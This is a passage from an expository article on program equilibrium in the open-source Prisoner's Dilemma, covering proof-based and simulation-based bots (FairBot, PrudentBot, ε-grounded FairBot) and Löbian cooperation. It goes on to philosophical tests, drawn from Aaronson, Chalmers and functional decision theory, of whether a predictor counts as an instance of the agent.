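CooperateBot fails the test involving DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot should pass because it defects against DefectBot, but it defects only because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that this search fails without proving its own consistency, but PA+1 can, so PA+1 also proves that FairBot defects.

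PA can check the PA+1 proof and confirm that it exists, even though PA does not accept the extra axiom. PA therefore proves that FairBot meets PrudentBot's test involving DefectBot. All that remains of PrudentBot's criterion is the condition it shares with FairBot:

[PrudentBot(FairBot) = C] ↔ □[FairBot(PrudentBot) = C]

The argument from Löb's theorem then works as before, and the two programs cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates with itself, because PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. If PrudentBot did both checks in PA, it would not cooperate with itself. Doing the DefectBot check in a system even stronger than PA+1 would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it exploitable.

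A program cannot get the same results if it bases its action only on what PA proves about its opponent's move against it. Suppose PA proves that such a program cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that this proof exists, and therefore that FairBot cooperates in return. Since PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates, the program cannot distinguish the two. Barasz and colleagues conclude that the program therefore also cooperates with CooperateBot. To tell them apart, a program must also consider how its opponent acts against a third program, such as DefectBot.

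### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents, meaning that their actions depend only on which statements about their opponent's behaviour are provable. For each modal agent X, there is a logical formula φ and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z,

[X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C])

Every statement about Z's action must appear inside a □ in φ. X therefore responds to whether the statement is provable, and not directly to whether it is true. FairBot's formula is □p, where p stands for "Z cooperates with me". PrudentBot's is

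□p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q)

where q stands for "Z cooperates with DefectBot" and ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ states that PA is consistent, so the right-hand part requires a PA proof that, if PA is consistent, Z defects against DefectBot. Such a proof exists exactly when PA+1 proves that Z defects against DefectBot.

Barasz and colleagues prove that the formulas alone determine the outcome of any match between two modal agents, and that a computer can work it out in finite time. One way is to evaluate the formulas in stages. At stage 0, every sentence of the form □p counts as true, as it would if PA were inconsistent and proved everything. At each later stage, □p counts as true if p was true at every earlier stage. The actions eventually stop changing, and if PA is sound, the agents take these final actions.

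The table shows some matches. Each cell gives the first program's action and then the second's. CupodBot here has no limit on proof length, so it defects exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects.

| Match | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot, FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| CupodBot, CupodBot | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot, CupodBot | C, D | D, C | D, C |
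| FairBot, DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot, FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot with both checks in PA, FairBot | C, C | D, C | D, D |

The top two rows show why FairBot cooperates with itself, even though mutual defection seems just as consistent. At stage 0, every statement counts as provable, including the statement that FairBot's opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates. This makes the same statement count as provable at stage 1, and so on. CupodBot would likewise find a proof that its opponent defects, so it defects at stage 0 and at every later stage. Two CupodBots therefore defect against each other, even though CupodBot cooperates when it finds no proof and FairBot defects, because the outcome depends on which action requires a proof.

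The last row shows what happens when PrudentBot does both checks in PA. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at stage 0, so "FairBot defects against DefectBot" never counts as provable at later stages. The modified PrudentBot therefore defects from stage 1 on, and FairBot defects from stage 2 on. In the original PrudentBot, the condition ¬□⊥ is false at stage 0, which makes the implication true there, so FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot at that stage doesn't make the check fail.

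### Behaviour and code

Barasz and colleagues call two agents behaviourally equivalent if, for every opponent, PA proves that both take the same action. They prove that a modal agent always takes the same action against behaviourally equivalent opponents. This holds because an opponent's code affects a modal agent only through the statements in φ, and replacing one statement with another inside a □ makes no difference if PA proves them equivalent.

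CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it can treat behaviourally equivalent opponents differently. A program that also compares its opponent with CliqueBot's exact code, but has an extra comment in its own text, is behaviourally equivalent to CliqueBot. CliqueBot defects against that program but cooperates with an exact copy of itself.

JustBot, another of Barasz and colleagues' examples, cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Its code differs from FairBot's because it contains a copy of FairBot's code instead of a reference to its own. A program can therefore exploit JustBot by cooperating only with opponents whose code is identical to FairBot's. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot and FairBot take the same action against every modal agent, and every modal agent treats the two alike.

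The theorem applies only when the equivalence is provable. For example, suppose a program cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and otherwise defects. If PA is consistent, this program always defects, just as DefectBot does, but PA cannot prove that it does. CupodBot therefore defects against DefectBot but cooperates with this program. So although modal agents ignore how their opponents' code is written, they can treat two programs differently even if both always do the same thing.

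The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, that proof-based and simulation-based programs are both more "behaviorist" than programs that compare code. He added that researchers mostly treat robustness as an intuitive idea and have not turned it into a formal solution concept. Filan raised the difficulty that "cooperate if the opponent is identical to me, otherwise defect" and "defect if the opponent differs from me, otherwise cooperate" seem to express the same rule. Yet programs written in these two ways behave differently, because each cooperates only with copies of its own text. A program could therefore respond only to behaviour and still treat the two programs differently.

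### Cooperation with a limit on proof length

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that applies when a program considers only proofs of at most k symbols. The original theorem might not help in this case, because the self-referential argument might need a longer proof. Let □ₙp mean that p has a proof of at most n symbols, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k.

**Parametric bounded Löb's theorem.** Suppose the formal system proves that, for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), where f is a computable function that grows fast enough. Then there is a threshold k̂ such that the system proves p(k) for all k > k̂.

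How fast f must grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the system verifies it from within. If the increase is proportional to the proof's length, f only has to grow faster than log k.

To apply the theorem to two FairBots with budget k, let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate, and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, each program finds the proof and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. The system can prove this for all k at once, so the theorem implies that p(k) is true for every sufficiently large k.

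The system proves one general statement about every k above the threshold. As with the counting loop, applying it to a particular k adds little more than the binary digits of k to the proof, so the proof always fits within the budget once k is large enough.

Critch extends the result to pairs of programs that need not resemble each other. He calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, of length at most

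k + G(length of the opponent's code)

The function G allows longer proofs against opponents with longer code. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate once both have large enough budgets, even if the budgets differ. A G-fair program may also cooperate under other conditions, so the result covers many programs besides FairBot. Critch and colleagues point out that a short proof must be able to show that the opponent cooperates, so a G-fair program need not cooperate with a program whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that program would cooperate.

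Critch and colleagues also study a program called CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation". It looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent does too, which is a weaker statement than the one FairBot must prove. With large proof budgets, CIMCICs cooperate with each other and with FairBot, even though each program's choice depends on what it can prove about the other.

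### Machine-checked matches

Duclaux and colleagues formalised these programs and their proof system in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The formalisation took about two months and has about 159,000 lines, most of which AI agents wrote. The kernel checks about 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and readers need to examine only ten definitions to see what the results are about.

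About 96,000 of the lines prove a weaker form of a fact that Critch and colleagues had assumed. If a sentence has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove that such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues assumed that the length of this second proof would be proportional to n, but Duclaux and colleagues proved only that it is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16. This bound is enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem, because the argument applies it only to proofs that are extremely short compared with k. But it doesn't guarantee cooperation at modest budgets. If those proofs had log₂ k symbols, (log₂ k)^16 would fall below k only once k passed about 2^108, or 3 × 10^32. The real threshold could be much lower, since the polynomial is only an upper bound.

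Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings of the twelve programs in their main table of outcomes. The other nine depend on the unsolved problem of how long a proof must be to show that a search has failed. The answer would also determine whether a PrudentBot with a limited budget cooperates with itself. This PrudentBot does both checks in one system with one budget, so it has no counterpart to the step from PA to PA+1.

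In DupocBot's match with CupodBot, swapping C and D throughout shows that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. For this argument to work, Duclaux and colleagues had to name programs in a way that changes with the swap. If a sentence of arithmetic referred to a program only by its code number, swapping the symbols for C and D would leave that number unchanged, and a sentence about DupocBot would still be about DupocBot. They therefore give each program and its mirror image a common code number, and name either one by combining this number with the symbols for C and D in a particular order. Swapping the symbols then turns a name for DupocBot into a name for CupodBot.

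The same argument shows that any program in their framework takes the opposite action from its mirror image when the two play each other. This is true for every budget, whereas the results that use Löb's theorem apply only to large ones.

The formalisation also led to a correction. Critch and colleagues described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it proves that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection, and they stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough budget, it defects against every program. The conditional "If DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is true whenever DIMCID defects. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore yield a proof of this conditional, which would make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves that DIMCID defects. This argument doesn't depend on the opponent's behaviour,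 so a program that searches for proofs about its opponent can still act the same way against every opponent.

### Simulation that stops by chance

Simulation can also avoid the regress if the programs act at random. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) introduced the ε-grounded FairBot, which follows two instructions:

1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent against this program and copy its action.

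When two of these programs play, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, but each run has a probability ε of ending the chain. The probability that there are exactly n runs, counting the outermost one, is (1 − ε)^(n−1) · ε. To find the expected number E, note that there is always one run, and with probability 1 − ε another chain of the same kind follows. So

E = 1 + (1 − ε)E, which gives E = 1/ε.

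The outermost run therefore has 1/ε − 1 runs nested inside it on average. If ε is 0.05, the average is 20 runs in total, 19 of them nested, and the chance of more than 100 runs is about 0.6%. The innermost run cooperates without simulating anything, and every run above it copies that action, so the programs always cooperate, however long the chain is. They still finish if only one of the two has a positive ε, so an ε-grounded FairBot can also play against a CopyBot.

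Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program's simulation of its opponent takes the place of the previous round.

The drawback of an ε-grounded FairBot is that it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Under the payoffs in Critch's table, a player who always defects against it earns 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε on average. Mutual cooperation earns 2, so defecting gains nothing as long as ε is at most 1/2, and two ε-grounded FairBots are then in equilibrium.

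### Do the two kinds of program cooperate?

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines what happens when one player submits a proof-based program and the other a simulation-based one. Oesterheld found that FairBot, CIMCIC, the ε-grounded FairBot and a modified PrudentBot all cooperate with one another. Each pair is in equilibrium under his payoffs if ε is at most 2/3.

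For FairBot against the ε-grounded FairBot, let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates for certain. The argument has three steps:

1. □B → A, because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of B.
2. A → B, because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. □B → B, from steps 1 and 2, so PA proves B by Löb's theorem. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

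The only difference from the match between two FairBots is that step 2 has no □. The ε-grounded FairBot responds to what FairBot actually does, whereas FairBot responds to what PA proves, so the match contains both kinds of prediction. With probability 1 − ε, the ε-grounded FairBot has to run FairBot's entire proof search, while FairBot relies on a short argument about a program that copies it. Oesterheld uses the idealised FairBot, which has no limit on proof length, and so ignores how long that search would take.

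CIMCIC looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. When the opponent is the ε-grounded FairBot, this follows directly from the opponent's instructions, so CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot must be changed to cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot. It requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε.

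PA can prove statements about such programs if one treats their random choices as an extra input, a string of random bits. For ε = 1/8, for instance, the program can cooperate outright when the first three bits are all 0. The proofs then have only two cases, strings that begin with three 0s and strings that don't.

### What simulation can achieve with more players

The ε-grounded FairBot breaks down with three players if each program has to simulate both of the others. Each run then starts two more with probability 1 − ε, so it starts 2 − 2ε runs on average. If ε is 0.05, the tenth level of nesting has about 613 runs on average. A run finishes if it starts no others or if both of the runs it starts finish, so the probability q that a run ever finishes satisfies q = ε + (1 − ε)q². The relevant solution is q = ε/(1 − ε), which means that about one run in 19 finishes when ε is 0.05.

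Simulating one randomly chosen opponent isn't always enough. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes a game in which Player 1 must punish whichever of the other two players defects first. If Player 1's program simulates only Player 2, and Player 2 defects, the program cannot determine whether Player 2 defected first or was responding to a defection by Player 3 in a deeper simulation.

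The paper's solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If this count, T, is 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs at T earlier time steps, passing each of them the sequence with some of the initial numbers removed. Every simulated program therefore gets a smaller T, so the simulations are nested at most T levels deep.

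This guarantees that the programs finish with probability 1, but for small ε the expected running time is still infinite, because each extra level multiplies the number of simulations by at least the number of players, while the chance of reaching that level falls only by a factor of 1 − ε. Most of these simulations are duplicates, so if the programs store and reuse the results, the expected running time becomes finite and polynomial in 1/ε, as long as each program's rule for choosing an action is quick to compute.

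With shared randomness, these simulation-based programs can support almost every outcome that program equilibrium allows. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, showed that programs that compare code, as CliqueBot does, can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. The simulation-based programs can support any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than that minimum.

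Two programs need shared randomness to predict each other without endless regress. A game among three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces shows why. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects gets 14 if the other two cooperate. The other two can prevent this by both hiring a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9, but if only one does, the defector still gets 14.

Suppose Pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4 and makes the same random choice throughout any one chain of simulations. The other two pirates each detect the defection at most 3/4 of the time. They simulate with independent random numbers, so both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 then averages 10.75 gold pieces, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, Pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Universal cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium for these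 programs, although CliqueBot-style programs can support it.

Simulation-based programs can again reach the full range of outcomes in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, because punishments then don't need to be coordinated. For games in general, the paper proves that no simulation-based programs of the kind it defines can match Tennenholtz's result without shared randomness. Exactly which equilibria they can reach is still open.

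## Tests for whether a predictor is an instance of the agent

Whether a FairBot that proves its opponent will cooperate has thereby run the opponent depends on what it takes for a physical process to run a computation. On one view, it is enough that the process suffices to predict the agent. On another, its causal structure must match the agent's, and on another, it must compute the same function. An exact simulation passes all of these tests, but a predictor that works by proof may pass some and fail others. Three predictors illustrate this:

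- A trace-writer predicts the counting program, with its limit set to 1,000,000, by carrying out each step and writing a sentence about the result.
- An invariant-prover predicts the same program in five steps, using the loop invariant.
- A Löbian predictor is a FairBot that proves, by way of Löb's theorem, that another FairBot will cooperate with it.

Two identical FairBots with the same input run the same program, so each would be an instance of the other even if neither predicted anything. We can isolate what the proof contributes by considering two FairBots that are written in different languages and search through proofs in different orders, but still cooperate.

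### Predictive sufficiency

Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He compares this to multiplication, where anything that simulates multiplication perfectly is multiplying. Likewise, a predictor that could forecast your behaviour as well as you can would contain another copy of you.

Aaronson argues that predicting a person's one choice in Newcomb's problem is as hard as predicting everything else about them. He imagines someone hesitating in front of the boxes. Annoyed with the predictor, they remember Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville who once scolded them for hiding candy bars under the bed. They decide to choose by counting the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar". The total is 27, an odd number, so they take one box. A predictor could hardly have foreseen this without knowing about the camp, the counsellor and the train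 of thought that led to them. Aaronson calls the prediction "you-complete", by analogy with "complete" problems in computer science, which are the hardest in their class and whose solution would make it possible to solve all the others.

A commenter on Aaronson's blog objected that predicting a person might not require emulating them completely. Aaronson answered that he defined a complete emulation as anything that can predict the person's behaviour. The commenter then suggested the predictor might need to predict only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that people could base their choice on any feeling or memory they liked, so anyone who could predict the choice should be able to predict those too, and he compared this to the halting problem.

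One of these replies is a definition, which can't be refuted but gives no reason to think that the predictor shares the agent's memories or feelings. The candy-bar story is meant to give that reason, but it assumes that the predictor could predict the agent's choice under every rule the agent might adopt. A comparison with the halting problem shows how strong this assumption is. Someone who could tell whether any given Turing machine halts could also find out whether a machine ever enters a particular state. They would alter the machine so that it halts if it enters that state and otherwise runs forever, and then work out whether the altered machine halts. This method requires answers about altered machines as well as the original. Similarly, someone who could predict a person's choice under every rule could learn almost anything about them, by considering a rule that ties the choice to the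 fact in question. But Newcomb's predictor faces an agent who decides in one particular way. If the agent is a program, its code already determines which of its memories and calculations affect the choice.

Predicting one of an agent's choices can be easier than predicting everything else it does. For example, an agent might play ten million games of chess against itself, then choose its action based on the length of its opponent's code. A predictor that skips the games can still predict the action, but it could not determine who won the seven-millionth game.

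FairBot is a counterexample that involves no idle calculation. A predictor limited to proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that FairBot cooperates with another FairBot, but if PA is consistent, the predictor can never prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

Aaronson gave a narrower version of his claim to another commenter, who had objected that people have limited computing power and cannot base a choice on just any aspect of their experience. The predictor now needs to be able to predict only the choice and anything else to which the choice might be sensitive. It then contains an instance of the agent at least at the moment of choosing. The chess games don't refute this version, because the choice isn't sensitive to them. But the predictor is then an instance of only the line that checks the length of the opponent's code.

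All three example predictors pass the test of predictive sufficiency, provided that "behaviour" means only the one action they predict. However, predictors that have almost nothing in common with the agent also pass. The commenter who first objected to Aaronson's argument also pointed out that if the argument became famous, a predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it. If everyone who accepted it took one box, a record that a person accepted it would be enough to predict their choice, and so would count as a copy of that person under this test.

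### Causal structure

A stricter test comes from a debate about whether ordinary objects run programs. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. For example, a rock is never in exactly the same total state twice between 12:00 and 12:07, because radiation and gravity constantly affect it. Putnam divided this time into seven intervals and grouped the rock's states in the odd-numbered intervals as A and those in the even-numbered intervals as B. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, like an automaton that alternates between two states. The same method can match the rock to any other automaton.

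Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam has matched the rock only to the trace of a single run. An automaton also has rules for states and inputs that don't come up in that run, and an implementation must reflect those rules too. On Chalmers's account, a physical system implements an automaton if one can map the system's states, inputs and outputs to the automaton's so that the following is true of every rule:

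(I, S) → (S′, O)

If the system were in a state that maps to S and received an input that maps to I, this would cause it to enter a state that maps to S′ and produce an output that maps to O. The rock doesn't satisfy this condition because, if the weather had been slightly different, the rock's state during one interval might not have led to the state that Putnam assigned to the next.

The condition is still too easy to meet for automata that take no input, such as the counting program. Chalmers shows that any system with a clock and a dial implements all of them. The clock reliably passes through a sequence of states, which can stand for the states in the program's run. The dial stays wherever someone sets it, so its other settings can stand for runs that start from other states.

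Adding inputs makes the condition for implementing an automaton harder to meet, but not hard enough. Chalmers compares an automaton that always outputs 0 with a complicated one that tests whether its input is prime and outputs 0 either way. The simple automaton also implements the complicated one if it is given a dial and a record of past inputs. He calls this result counterintuitive.

His solution describes a computation's state as a list of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], with a rule for how each component changes. In an implementation, each component must correspond to a separate physical region, and the regions must affect one another as the rules specify. For the counting program, the components could be the digits of the counter. When the units digit goes from 9 to 0, this must cause the tens digit to go up by one, whatever the other digits are. A clock has no separate parts that interact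 in this way.

A system can still meet this condition without the right kind of structure, but only by becoming enormous. If there are three components and each records the previous contents of all three, the system triples in size at every step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers thinks such systems shouldn't count as implementations, but he leaves open exactly how to exclude them.

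Ned Block described a more familiar case in 1981, a giant lookup table that lists an output for every possible series of inputs. For an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a table could list every opponent with code up to a certain length, along with the agent's action against it. A predictor could look up the right answer without any reasoning. Chalmers says that the simpler account of implementation may allow a lookup table to implement every automaton, and he finds it troubling that an infinite table might then be as conscious as a person. Under the requirement about components, an ordinary table doesn't qualify, because its entries don't interact. Compiling the table may have required running the agent once for each entry, but those runs would have happened before the predictor consulted it.

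One can apply Chalmers's definition to the example predictors, although his paper isn't about proofs. If someone changed the trace-writer's latest sentence so that the counter read 7 instead of 12, the next sentence would give the counter as 8, as the counting program's rules require. The trace-writer doesn't quite match the counting program, because it puts each new value in a new place on the page, so no fixed region corresponds to a digit. But Chalmers concedes that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since ordinary computers also move values around in memory. He suggests that such a machine could implement a more complex automaton with the right mathematical relation to the original. If so, the trace-writer is an instance of the counting program.

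A predictor can also have a complete trace without having run the program. An alphabetical search through all strings includes the trace of the counting program, but the search generates it from the string before it, not by counting. If someone altered one sentence in the trace, the proof checker would reject the whole string instead of continuing from the altered value. At most, the checker carries out isolated steps of the program. A trace found this way is similar to Chalmers's example of a videotape of his life, which he remarks might go through the same sequence of states as he did but wouldn't be a cognitive system.

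The invariant-prover fails the test because no part of it holds the counter's value, so nothing in it would change from 7 to 8. The Löbian predictor also fails. Its proof contains sentences about what is provable, but none describes a stage of the other FairBot's search, and the predictor's own search follows a different order and is run by a different program.

These verdicts depend on how much of the agent's processing one considers essential. Every system implements many automata, including a trivial one with a single state. An agent that returns C and a predictor that proves it does so might both implement a very simple automaton that goes from "undecided" to "C". Chalmers discusses a principle that would make such a simple automaton the one that matters. According to this principle, if a system implements two automata that each suffice to produce its behaviour, and the more detailed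 one implements the simpler one, then the system's cognitive properties come from the simpler one and the extra detail is irrelevant.

Chalmers points out that, by a standard theorem, any two finite-state automata that always give the same outputs for the same inputs implement a common, simpler automaton. If the principle were true and minds were finite-state automata, any two systems that behaved alike would therefore be mentally alike. He concludes that one must give up either the principle or the idea that such automata are the basis of cognition. For proof-based predictors, the principle would turn the test of causal structure into a test of outputs alone. Denying that the invariant-prover is an instance requires treating the passage through a million values as part of the agent's computation, not just as a slow way to get an answer.

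### Computing the same function

Yudkowsky and Soares don't require a predictor to go through the agent's states. They propose functional decision theory as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory. An agent using it considers what would happen if its decision function had a different output. It supposes that everything that subjunctively depends on the function, as two calculators' displays depend on the same sum, would change too.

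Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends on the calculation. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other, because if the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

Yudkowsky and Soares express the difference from causal decision theory by changing one variable. Let V be the value of the outcome, and let do(X = x) mean that one sets X to x, updates everything that depends on X and holds everything else fixed. A causal theorist chooses the act a that maximises

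E(V | do(Act = a))

whereas a functional theorist chooses the a that maximises

E(V | do(F = a))

where F is the output of the agent's decision function. In Newcomb's problem, both the act and the prediction depend on F. One-boxing and two-boxing therefore have the same expected values as in evidential decision theory, and the agent takes one box. But the calculation requires a diagram of what depends on F, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for drawing it. They describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

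They allow the predictor to use a mental model of the agent, a simulation or notes on scratch paper, and such notes could well be a short proof. In their discussion of Newcomb's problem, the agent has a "twin" in the predictor's mind if the predictor represents the agent's decision function accurately. Later they define dependence in terms of two systems that compute the same function. These two conditions don't quite match, because a theorem can accurately state what a function returns for one input without giving its value for any other. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, allow the other system to run "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm, and acknowledge that a complete theory needs an account of similarity between algorithms.

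Matching outputs are not enough to show that a predictor's output depends on the agent's deliberation. Suppose an agent deliberates for a long time and always takes one box, while a second program prints "one box" whatever its input. The two compute the same function in the mathematical sense because they always give the same answer. But the second program would still have printed "one box" if the agent's deliberation had led to two-boxing, so a predictor that used it would always be right about the agent only by luck.

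A post titled *dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* offers a criterion that excludes such cases. A prediction depends on the agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that persist when one chooses different source code for the agent. All three example predictors meet this criterion. Raising the counting program's limit to 1,000,001 makes the trace-writer and the invariant-prover both predict D instead of C. Replacing the second FairBot with DefectBot prevents the first from finding a proof of cooperation. No such change affects the printing program's output. One reader called the criterion imperfect because functional decision theory should also apply to humans, for whom it is less clear what choosing different source code would mean.

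A proof-based predictor can fail this criterion. If it uses a default forecast when its proof search fails, it agrees with the agent only when a short enough proof exists or the default happens to be right. So the Löbian predictor may agree with its opponent's function in one match but not in another.

### Objections to the test of function

MacAskill objects that a predictor might rely on a mere correlate, such as whether the agent is Scottish or English. This is a problem for functional decision theory if one thinks one-boxing is right in every Newcomb problem. In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, several people reply that two-boxing is right when the predictor considers only nationality, because English agents won't get the million whatever they do and might as well take the thousand. One commenter adds that even an evidential theorist might agree, since an English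 agent who takes one box has no chance of finding a million in it if the predictor never fills the box for the English.

This reply seems right for a predictor that uses a single fact already known to the agent. More broadly, MacAskill sees no sharp line between a correlate and a prediction. Suppose some physical trait causes people to take one box and also causes money to appear in it. On his reading of functional decision theory, the agent should take both boxes. If instead an observer notices the trait, concludes that the person will one-box and adds the money, then on the same reading the agent should take one box. MacAskill imagines a series of cases in which the observer understands less and less of what they are doing, and finds it implausible that a tiny change somewhere in the series could reverse what is rational.

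Some respondents point out that every decision theory recommends sudden changes. For example, if the price of one hotel slowly rises past that of another, the best choice switches at a particular moment. This answers the objection if dependence comes in degrees, since the advantage of one-boxing could then shrink gradually until it disappears. To show how, one commenter suggests that perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that it influences how they choose. If a Scottish agent who had read it were to choose differently, the others who had read it might too, which would slightly weaken the pattern that the predictor relies on. But the comparison with hotel prices doesn't help if dependence requires two systems to run the same algorithm, and they either do or don't.

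MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He describes a foreign calculator that is like an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then negates it. If the sign means "positive" in that country, both calculators do the same thing and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves settles which description is right. By the same reasoning, whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm would depend on an arbitrary choice of how to read its symbols. He adds that if one allows any mapping, some process in the US economy might match the agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to suppose that the economy depended on its choice.

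One reply is that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a systematic translation turns each one's behaviour into the other's, and that this is all the theory needs. A simulation that outputs "deux boîtes" is still a simulation of someone who takes two boxes. In a Newcomb problem, the predictor's actions also limit how its symbols can be interpreted. If it puts the million in the box when its proof ends in a certain symbol, then that symbol means "one box" in that problem. This doesn't fully solve the problem of the economy, because under a strange enough mapping, almost anything could still count as running the agent's algorithm.

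Chalmers's account would exclude most of those strange mappings, and he argues that whether a system implements a given automaton is an objective matter. But on his account the invariant-prover and the Löbian predictor don't run the agent's computation, and functional decision theory was meant to cover predictors that only represent the agent. To include them, the theory needs a notion of sameness that is looser than Chalmers's but strict enough to exclude the economy. The criterion about changing the source code is a candidate, since a change in the agent's code would change what the predictor proves and leave the economy unchanged.

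Functional decision theory depends on facts about which computations are running. Another commenter says that anyone who thinks minds are computations also needs such facts, to say whether an organism is suffering. If the facts don't exist, that is a problem for much more than functional decision theory, but this argument doesn't show that they do exist.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to what the agent has to imagine. A mathematical function's output can't be other than it is, so an agent that in fact takes one box must suppose a mathematical falsehood when it considers taking two. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If the function returned "two boxes", the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes two boxes, which is false but not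 impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They regard this as a technical difficulty, because mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved statements that may turn out to be contradictory, and because an agent only has to consider how predictions would change if its output changed. Schwarz's alternative might avoid the impossibility, but it would not settle which predictions change along with the agent. For example, someone who supposes they are a two-boxer must still decide whether to suppose that the predictor's proof would have been different.

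The table gives the verdicts, along with those for a lookup table. The last column uses the criterion about source code.

| Predictor | Suffices to predict the action | Has the agent's causal structure | Computes the same function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-writer | Yes | Yes, if it derives each step from the last | Yes |
| Invariant-prover | Yes | No | Yes |
| Löbian predictor | Yes, in this match | No | Yes, in this match |
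| Lookup table | Yes | No | Yes, if its compiler worked from the agent's code |

Cooper and colleagues distinguish exact copies of an agent, which have all the same observations, from "decision theoretic" copies, which only act as the agent does in all relevant situations. The invariant-prover and the Löbian predictor could at most contain copies of the second kind.

### Whether a proof could host experiences

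The choice between these tests may also matter for how we treat conscious beings. If predicting a person's reaction to pain created another instance of that person, the prediction might involve pain. One commenter on MacAskill's essay suggests, without argument, that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent might be conscious, even if it isn't a simulation. Aaronson comes close to this view when he says that whenever you think about something relevant to the boxes, you should be unsure whether the thoughts are yours or the predictor's.

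Chalmers defends a more limited claim, that having the right causal organisation is enough for having a mind, whatever the medium. He considers this plausible but not obvious. In John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, a person carries out a computer program by hand. Chalmers holds that the marks on paper have a causal organisation distinct from that of the person's brain, so if the program were sufficient for a mind, we should expect a second mind in the room. By the same reasoning, someone who wrote out the trace of a conscious program step by step might bring about its experiences. A proof that used an invariant instead would give no such reason to expect experiences. Chalmers's view wouldn't rule them out, though, because he argues only that the right organisation is sufficient for a mind, not that it is necessary.

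Some philosophers doubt that experience could depend on what a system would have done in other circumstances. In an argument Chalmers mentions, Tim Maudlin considers blocking a connection in a currently inactive part of the system. This would change how the system would respond to other inputs, and therefore which computation it implements, but Maudlin finds it implausible that blocking the connection could change what the system is experiencing at that moment.

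If only the actual sequence of states matters, a recording of a conscious program's run might host experiences just as the run does. So might a trace found by alphabetical search, even though the search never ran the program. A short proof would not, because it doesn't contain the sequence. But Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over any finite period, every open physical system implements the trace of a given program running on a given input. Such systems include rocks and a computer that finds a five-line proof. He concludes from this that no functional account can explain feelings or visual experiences, rather than that rocks have them.

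## A formal test based on what the physical state reveals

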